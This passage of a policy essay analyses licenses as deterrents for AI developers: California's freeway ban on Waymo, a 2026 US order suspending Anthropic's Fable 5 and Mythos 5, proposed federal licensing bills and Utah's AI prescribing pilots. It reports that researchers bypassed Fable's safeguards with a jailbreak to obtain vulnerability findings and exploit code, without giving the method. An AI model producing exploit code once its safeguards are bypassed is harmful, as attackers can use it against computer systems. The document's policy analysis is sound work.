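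The DMV soon used its new powers against Waymo. In May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into active freeway construction zones, and the company paused its freeway rides until late July. On November 5 three of its cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state until the company shows that they can handle such situations. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures.

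Waymo kept its permits and its service on ordinary streets. By then it was providing more than half a million rides a week across its markets, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so a full suspension would have stranded far more passengers than Cruise's did. The DMV could impose a freeway ban within a week. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

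## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Waymo and Cruise had applied for the permits that California restricted, but no federal law requires an American company to get a permit before it releases an AI model. Even so, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic, a San Francisco company, to take its two newest models offline. They did not return to general use until July 1. Anthropic's freedom to offer its models was therefore much like a license that the government could revoke, even though the government had never issued one.

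### The voluntary framework of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On June 2 President Trump responded with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

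Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The clause limits what officials may do under the new framework, but it does not affect the powers they already had, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### Three days on the market

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable was meant for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, while Mythos went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too.

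Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

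### The government's reasons and the company's objection

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that they were particularly concerned about military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos is better at this work than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards kept the same abilities from Fable's users.

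The administration also complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026).

Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It did not think a narrow bypass justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and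 that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

These tests are good evidence that the Amazon technique did little harm by itself. They do not settle whether a bypass found so soon after release was a sign of worse ones to come, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of abilities. Almost all the published technical evidence also comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, though it reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing center agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

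### How the models came back

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed an export license to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Four days later Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on both models.

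By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Lutnick wrote in a June 30 letter that the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic announced further commitments, including early access for government testers and a share of its computing power for government research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change". A doctor on probation practices under similar conditions, but a medical board acts under a statute, and the doctor can appeal to a court.

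OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, faced a milder restriction. On June 25 Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, before launch, the first request of its kind. OpenAI complied the next day by releasing the model to about 20 partners, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the "long-term default". On July 9, with the government's approval, it opened GPT-5.6 to the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the talks, without specifying them, Fortune (2026) reported.

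The order against Anthropic probably made that request harder to refuse, but it can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month, since before the order. It had expected a staggered release, though not one in which the government approved each customer.

### What the interruption cost

Nobody has published a figure for the revenue Anthropic lost in June. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's IPO prospectus warns of possible "material revenue losses" from the government's actions in February. About June, Anthropic warned that similar orders could follow and cause "significant reputational harm". *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, a Weiss Ratings investment newsletter, points out that customers had used Fable for only three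 days, too short a time to come to depend on it, and that two revenue figures taken about two and a half months apart cannot isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension.

Forecasts suggest that the order mainly hurt Anthropic's prospects in a bad scenario. FutureSearch reran its financial model of the company after the government lifted the controls. Its low-end estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days after listing its shares rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch thought that between half and three-quarters of the downside damage had been undone. This is one forecaster's model and not a market price, but the pattern makes sense, because investors had more reason to care about the risk of another order than about 19 days of lost sales.

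Organizations in allied countries also lost a tool for defending their computer systems. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for the European Union to have its own AI. If foreign customers act on that concern, permission to sell abroad will be worth less to every American developer, including those the government never acted against.

### A license without published terms

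The order suggests that c in the deterrence condition, the chance of losing permission once the government objects, can be high. The government had no written procedure to follow and could act within hours. It could also act without leaving customers stranded, since they could fall back on Anthropic's older models, much as Waymo's passengers could still ride on ordinary streets. So the regulator's reluctance to withdraw a license, which usually weakens it as a deterrent, was smaller here than with Crown or TD Bank.

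The weakness lay in the link between conduct and loss. Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House staffer, had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball argued that the supposedly voluntary program was really an involuntary licensing regime, and that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a license. Ball meant this literally, because the administration itself did not seem to know what safeguards would satisfy it. (Ball would rather have the government oversee the companies than approve individual models.)

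Suppose, for illustration, that a suspension would cost a developer $5 billion and that strong safeguards cost $300 million more than weak ones. If the government publishes a sensible test, strong safeguards might cut the chance of a suspension from 30 percent to 5 percent. That reduction is worth $1.25 billion to the developer, so it pays for them. If any narrow jailbreak can trigger a suspension, and every model has some, strong safeguards might cut the chance only to 25 percent. That reduction is worth $250 million, less than the extra cost, so the developer chooses weak safeguards.

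Vague rules do not always have this effect. A company that doesn't know where the limit is may stay well clear of it if it knows which direction is safer, and Anthropic did respond to the order by blocking more requests. The administration's complaint about Anthropic's response to Amazon could also have given other developers a clear lesson to take outside reports of jailbreaks seriously. But they could hardly rely on that lesson when Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the report and the directive had not specified the problem.

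There is a reasonable case for letting officials act first and explain later when a danger is new. Lawmakers could not have written a good rule in advance for abilities that hardly existed a year earlier. A hearing before the order would have left Fable online for weeks, and if the government had been right about the danger, attackers could have used that time to break into systems that nobody could secure quickly enough. Secrecy can also be useful, because publishing a jailbreak or the exact threshold of a test helps people evade it. Even a critical paper, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, accepts that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model and that another administration might have done the same.

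That argument justifies a quick suspension better than it justifies what followed. California's DMV can act just as fast against a robotaxi company, but only on published grounds and subject to a hearing. Officials could have given Anthropic the evidence in confidence without telling attackers anything. The need for speed also fades with time. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June and declined to publish it, so developers still could not read its terms. Bills in Congress would write into law a power to restrict models.

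### Leverage over unrelated matters

The Commerce Department gains nothing from keeping Fable offline, so it has little reason to seize the hostage in the way Williamson feared. But an official who can withdraw a valuable permission may be able to get something in return for not withdrawing it.

Suppose an official wants a concession unrelated to safety from the same developer, which would lose $5 billion in a suspension. The concession would cost the developer $100 million, so it will give way if it thinks refusing raises the chance of a suspension by more than two percentage points. If the permission is worth twice as much, one point is enough. The official doesn't have to make a threat, and a court would find it hard to prove one. A larger stake therefore strengthens deterrence but also makes the license more useful to an official with other aims.

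Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute when the order came. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Fortune (2026) reported that two days after the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that the department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building" and that every passing day proved the decision right. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which made another sudden order a particularly awkward prospect.

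None of this proves retaliation, and several facts count against it. The concern began with Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The government also restricted OpenAI, though more gently. The controls ended within three weeks, and the conditions Lutnick listed all concerned security, with no mention of the Pentagon's demands. The report may simply have frightened the Commerce Department. But outsiders cannot tell, because an order with no published standard looks much the same whether the motive is safety or retaliation.

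A column in Semafor partly blamed the trouble on how Anthropic talked about its business, including chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Avoiding such remarks may be sound advice for dealing with this administration, but a forecast about employment has no bearing on whether Fable's safeguards work. If the remarks affected Anthropic's treatment, the government was using the permission to discipline speech.

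Broadcasting offers a clearer example of that. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses individual television stations, and in September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, suggested that stations carrying ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel risked fines or the loss of their licenses because of Kimmel's remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Within hours Nexstar, a large station owner that needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion purchase of a competitor, said it would drop the show, and ABC suspended it. ABC brought the show back the following week, after a public outcry. Station licenses, unlike Anthropic's permission, are based on a statute. The FCC cannot revoke one without a hearing, but the companies pulled the show before the FCC had begun that process.

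## Proposals to license AI developers

In May 2023, three years before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate panel that Congress should create an agency to license any AI project above a certain level of capability. The agency should also be able to "take that license away", he said. He also wanted federal safety standards and independent audits. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed a new agency and wanted existing ones to regulate how people use AI.

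Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 with a different message. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* that he said American companies needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", because the United States was ahead of China by "not a huge amount of time". OpenAI's interests may partly explain the change. In 2023 it had a clear lead, and a license it could easily get might have held others back. By 2025 the competitors Altman talked about were Chinese, and they would not need an American license to build models at home. But the senators' priorities had changed too, and the 2025 hearing was about winning the race with China.

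### Blocking a model and revoking a company's license

If a government blocks one model, the developer loses sales of that model but keeps its staff, customers and older models, and it can release an improved version once officials are satisfied. Revoking the developer's license would also take away the profits it expected from every future model. The June 2026 order blocked two models and did not restrict the rest of Anthropic's business.

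Congress has passed none of the proposals so far, and most would only let the government block a model. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, S. 5616 (U.S. Senate, 2024), and Senator Josh Hawley followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a much stricter bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Three senators were negotiating another bill that month, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) gives the terms that Reuters had learned from people close to the talks. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked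 AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the draft's main provisions.

| Proposal | What a developer could lose | Who would decide | Grounds | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Permission to release one model | A new Commerce Department office | Weak safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber threats | Until a new review or an appeal succeeds |
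| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Permission to release any advanced system | The Energy Department, which runs the tests | Refusing to take part or to hand over materials | Until the developer complies |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (2026) | A charter to build or sell advanced AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Not specified in the sponsors' summary | Not specified in the sponsors' summary |
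| Senate draft (September 2026) | Permission to release one model | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | The government judges the model unsafe | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Permission to release or offer one model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | An imminent risk of a catastrophe | Whatever the court orders |

Under S. 5616, a developer would test its own model with an evaluation designed by the Commerce Department. The new office would then have 90 days to review the model. If it prohibited the release, it would have to explain why, and the developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Because the office would review models only before release, the review would work mainly as a screening test, like the exams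 that medical graduates take. After release, the bill would rely mostly on fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its other rules.

Under Hawley's bill, a company that refused to join the Energy Department's testing program could not deploy any advanced system, but a developer that took part would keep its permission even if its models did badly in the tests. The bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so the minimum fine would be about 1 percent of its daily revenue. The bill does not itself create licenses, but it would give the Energy Secretary 360 days to recommend permanent rules, which could include them. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

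In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a House bill that covers models already in use. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and would penalize a company that ignored the order by up to $20 million a day.

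Only Sanders and Casar's bill would require the company itself to have a license. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (a measure of the computing used in training). Once the new department had its staff and rules in place, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that a company that broke the pause, or the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence, would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. People who broke either rule could spend up to 20 years in prison.

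*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or slow down if their safeguards fell behind. The companies had put up nothing to forfeit if they broke those promises, and the bill would create a hostage by threatening them with dissolution. Developers might still doubt that any government would dissolve a company whose products hundreds of millions of people use, given how reluctant regulators were to close one casino. The engineers of a dissolved company could also take most of what they know to another one, so the threat would deter shareholders more than the people who build the models.

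### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft would make blocking a model harder than it was in June. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report imminent risks to the department within 72 hours.

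Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would also have to decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

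The duty to consider the developer's losses would weaken deterrence, because it would write into law the reluctance medical boards show to take away a valuable license. The more a model earned, the more harm a developer could show the court, and the harder it would be for the department to win.

The draft does address a real problem, since the June order came with no published standard and no hearing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought that experience had made Anthropic more afraid of the government's power over the company than worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted in law and that Anthropic would rewrite the section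 overriding state laws.

### Protection from lawsuits as the premium

A license can be valuable even if it does not keep competitors out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license private bodies, which would set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Certification would be optional. A certified developer would gain protection from tort suits (claims for injury or damage) over harm that users cause by misusing its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. The developer would be audited every year and would lose the protection if it stopped meeting the standards.

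If a developer expects misuse lawsuits to cost $500 million a year and certification to cost $50 million, the certificate is worth $450 million a year, or $4.5 billion at a discount rate of 10 percent. A new competitor can also get a certificate without reducing the value of the first developer's, whereas a new bank in town reduces the value of the old bank's charter.

Customers pay the premium when a license restricts competition, but under Ball's plan the cost falls on victims of misuse, who can no longer recover their losses from the developer. Ball suggests that lawmakers could withhold full protection above a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million. That would leave victims of the worst disasters with a claim, but it would also make the certificate less valuable. The certificate would be worth little if courts rejected most misuse lawsuits anyway. Ball argues that the law on this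 is unsettled. The uncertainty probably adds to the certificate's value, since a developer that fears an unpredictable jury has more reason to want protection.

Developers would probably look for the most lenient private regulator. To deter this, Ball proposes a shared penalty. The commission can revoke a private regulator's license for negligence, and every developer that regulator certified then loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid a lax regulator. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. A careful developer could lose its certificate because of a competitor's misconduct, so behaving well does less to lower its risk. And since only a handful of American companies build frontier models, one regulator might certify most of them, and the commission would hesitate to strip the whole industry of protection.

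Ball drew on *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also proposed that governments license competing private regulators. Their plan would require every company in the regulated field to choose a regulator, whereas Ball's would let companies decline to take part. But companies under Hadfield and Clark's plan would get no special benefit from joining that they could later lose, so the main hostage would be the regulator's own license. A developer that fell out with its regulator could also switch to another, as brokers with bad records moved to state insurance regulators. Ball's shared penalty would give the new regulator's existing clients a reason to object to such a developer.

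### What a developer's license would be worth

A developer that lost its license could still sell older models, advise customers or rent out its computers, so the license is worth only the additional earnings from frontier models.

The leading developers are not yet earning a premium in the ordinary sense. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. Investors are paying for the large profits they expect later, as they did with Cruise. Anthropic raised money in 2026 at a valuation of $900 billion, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

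Most of the value a leading AI developer would lose with its license comes from its skill, data and computing power, and little comes from legal protection. The developer resembles a doctor whose earnings mostly compensate for years of training. The government could give such companies a lot to lose without restricting entry, because even a license available to any competent company would put their existing value at risk if it could be revoked.

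The stake may not last, however, because AI quickly becomes cheap. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If a model's profit fell at the same rate, a model that reached the market 90 days late would earn 53 percent of what it would have earned on time. That probably overstates the loss, because the developer's own costs fall as well, but it shows how expensive the review in S. 5616 could be. A careful developer could lose nearly half of its profit to the delay even if its model passed, while a careless developer would lose all of it if the office blocked its model for good. Only the difference between these losses gives developers a reason to be careful, and a faster review would make that difference larger.

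Because each model loses its value quickly, permission to sell any one model is a small hostage compared with permission to build the next ten. If officials block a model in its second year, the developer may barely notice, but revoking its license would still prevent it from building any future models.

Even a company-wide license is worth less if the holder may soon fall behind its rivals. Suppose a developer earns $12 billion a year more than it could without frontier models. If it expects these extra earnings to continue indefinitely, the license is worth $120 billion at a discount rate of 10 percent. A 30 percent chance each year that rivals will permanently overtake it raises the effective discount rate to 40 percent and reduces the license's value to $30 billion.

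Some of those rivals would have no license to lose. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and the best of these models come from Chinese companies and trail the leading American models by some months. A licensed developer can charge a premium only for what the free models cannot yet do. S. 5616 would cover foreign and open-weight models if people in the United States could use them, but regulators could not recall copies that users had already downloaded. If American developers had to wait for reviews while foreign ones did not, the American lead would shrink and the licenses would lose value. Bank charters lost value in a similar way when savers moved to money-market funds, which were not subject to the interest ceilings.

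Competition makes revocation more believable, because a regulator worries less about customers who can switch to another model. A policy that protected developers' profits from competition would therefore make a license more valuable but revocation less likely.

### Whether fewer rivals would mean safer models

Limiting the number of developers might improve safety even if nobody ever lost a license. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to be first to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus the team's safety level.

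Suppose every team can see how capable the others are, and losing the race is as bad for a team as a disaster. The leading team then sets its safety level equal to its lead over the second team. If it is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can win by choosing anything below 0.1. So the leader chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With more teams, the two most capable are usually closer together. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five.

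| How a team values a rival's safe win | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 67% | 83% |
| Half as good as its own | 42% | 67% |

In the first row, licensing two teams instead of five would cut the risk from 83 to 67 percent. Keeping all five teams but making a rival's safe win half as good for each team as its own would cut the risk by almost the same amount. Agreements to share the benefits of AI might therefore achieve as much as a limit on entry, without creating a protected group of companies. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, which is a problem for any licensing system that publishes test results.

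In the model, the leader's safety depends only on the gap between it and its closest rival. If that rival is in China, licensing fewer American companies would not widen the gap, and slowing the American leader with reviews would narrow it. Altman made a version of this argument in 2025.

Later work found that racing does not always call for stricter rules. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, modeled companies that could ignore safety to develop AI faster. When the race could be won quickly, companies that did so tended to win, but this conflicted with what was best for society only at some levels of risk. When the race took longer, encouraging more risk would have made society better off under some conditions.

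Armstrong and colleagues' model also covers a single race with one winner, so no team has future profits to protect. Developers in the real market release new models every few months, and a company that loses the lead can regain it, so it has a reason to keep its license. Klein and Leffler's argument about a known last period implies that this reason lasts only while companies expect the competition to continue. A developer that thinks the next model will settle the race has little reason to care about a license to build the one after it, and that is when its carelessness would do the most damage.

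### Objections to licensing developers

The most common objection is that licenses would protect the companies that already lead. Even fair rules would cost a small company more relative to its size. If compliance costs $100 million a year, a developer with $40 billion in revenue spends a quarter of a percent of it, while a startup may spend everything it has. S. 5616 states that new requirements should not bar new entrants. That aim is hard to reconcile with the theory of charter value, in which a license is worth protecting because it keeps entrants out.

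Supporters can reply that frontier models are so expensive that a license would add little to the barrier to entry. Ball and Ramakrishnan write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that only five to ten American companies build them. They suggest applying rules to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing each year, which would exempt a startup until it was spending on the scale of the leaders. They do not propose a license, but their threshold would suit one because it would apply to the whole company and not just its latest model.

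Capture, where the industry comes to control its regulator, is a harder problem. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one, and many still own its shares. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus who also testified in 2023, favored a new agency but thought AI companies should not be trusted to recommend the rules by themselves. Doctors' control of medical boards supports this worry. Ball suggests making staff at private regulators sell their shares, keeping people who have recently worked in the industry off the regulators' boards, and limiting the proportion of such people on the staff. Paying staff enough to compete with the developers' salaries would also help, though this would be easier for Ball's private regulators than for a government agency.

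Some opponents think a separate agency would be a mistake even if the industry did not capture it. Forkast reports that in September 2026 all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating regulators just for AI and favor using existing ones. Existing regulators know the industries they oversee, but none has the job of checking a general-purpose model before a developer sells it to all those industries.

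A license also needs a standard that the holder can break, but nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model is safe. The proposals use training computation as a rough sign of danger. S. 5616 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 line. They also list questions that any such measure raises, such as whether to count a training run that failed and had to be restarted. Testing what a model can do avoids some of these problems, though a test can miss abilities that users find later. S. 5616 would compare what a person could do with and without the model.

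The better reply is to make a license depend mainly on conduct that officials can check. A regulator may not be able to tell whether a model is safe, but it can find out whether the developer handed over the model for testing, protected it from theft and reported incidents on time. Hawley's bill uses such conditions, and Ball's plan withdraws legal protection from developers that deceive. The regulator would also have to be lenient with developers that reported failures honestly, or they would have the same reason to keep quiet that Cruise had.

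## Licenses for AI systems that practice a profession or run a firm

While Congress debates whether to license the companies that build AI, Utah has begun letting AI systems do work that its law reserves for licensed professionals. In January 2026 the state opened a pilot in which software from Doctronic handles prescription renewals. In October it let an app from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. Utah officials insist that neither company holds a license, but both hold a permission that the state can withdraw. The same questions therefore apply about what the permission is worth and who would bear the loss if the state withdrew it.

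### What Utah permits

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it sign agreements that suspend particular rules for one product. The agency that regulates the trade must also sign. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) commits the state's licensing division not to punish Doctronic for letting software renew prescriptions for drugs on a fixed list. The list contains no controlled substances, and the software may not start a drug or change a dose. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label and answers questions about side effects and other medicines. The system then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

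Nolla's app goes further by making the diagnosis. It examines photographs of the patient's face, scores the acne, and picks from approved creams and gels. It has to turn away minors, pregnant patients, and anyone with severe acne.

Doctors check Nolla's prescriptions less as the pilot goes on. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In a second stage, covering 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them afterward, every day. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes a somewhat different schedule, with two independent doctors in the opening stage, weekly reviews in the next, and monthly audits of at least 10 percent of cases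 in the last. To leave the opening stage, the app must agree with its reviewers at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a case it should have refused.

Doctronic's version had thresholds of 250 patients and then 1,000, followed by monthly checks of 5 to 10 percent of renewals. The state later applied the 250-patient threshold to each group of drugs separately and removed two drugs from the list. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and that reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. That rate would not have met Nolla's 95 percent threshold. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review.

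Sampling should catch a faulty AI system more easily than a faulty doctor. Doctronic logs every decision, and software that gets one kind of case wrong will probably get it wrong again. If it makes the same mistake 50 times, a 10 percent sample has a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one. The reviewer still has to recognize the mistake and report it.

### How the permission ends, and who would pay

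Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets the state's AI policy office end an agreement "at any time and for any reason", and a participant has no expectation of a property right or license. On paper, this makes revocation far easier than it is for a doctor, who gets a hearing. But when 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board wrote on April 20, 2026 to urge an immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, the state declined. Officials explained the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that a doctor was still approving every prescription renewal. That was a reasonable answer at that stage, but it gives little indication of what they would do once the software was working alone. The office that decides also has a duty to foster innovation. The board's motives are open to question too, since doctors were asking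 the state to stop a competitor.

Officials have a milder penalty than removal. Companies must report a severe injury to a patient within 24 hours, and the system then goes back to full review by doctors. A company that reports honestly temporarily loses the savings from automation, while one that hides an injury risks removal. Cruise did not face this difference in penalties when it briefed California's regulators.

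The company has little direct income to lose. Nolla's price starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), so 500 patients would bring in about $30,000 a year. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that Doctronic charges $4 a renewal. Neither sum would pay for the doctors. If the permission is valuable, it is because a good record in Utah might help the company enter other states. If the state ended the pilot, Doctronic could still run its free health chatbot and its $39 video visits. An agreement lasts 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, so the holder knows that the permission in this form will end within three years.

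Patients keep their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service, and the state requires participants to carry malpractice insurance for AI or self-insure.

A licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription, and the state says publicly that the licensing standards for such doctors are "untouched". But under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. The doctor in the earlier example stood to lose $150,000 a year by losing a license, several times what the Nolla pilot might earn. Utah already had this large hostage and gave up part of it. Perhaps no doctor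 would have lent their name otherwise, but the main threat to the doctor is now a civil lawsuit.

The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

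### Licensing the software as a practitioner

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has already crossed the line into "giving something that is not human a medical license". He does not necessarily oppose AI prescribing but wants standards comparable to those for doctors, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, Bressman and colleagues proposed that clinical AI follow a path similar to a doctor's, with tests, supervised practice and a defined scope. Representative David Schweikert's bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA has cleared it.

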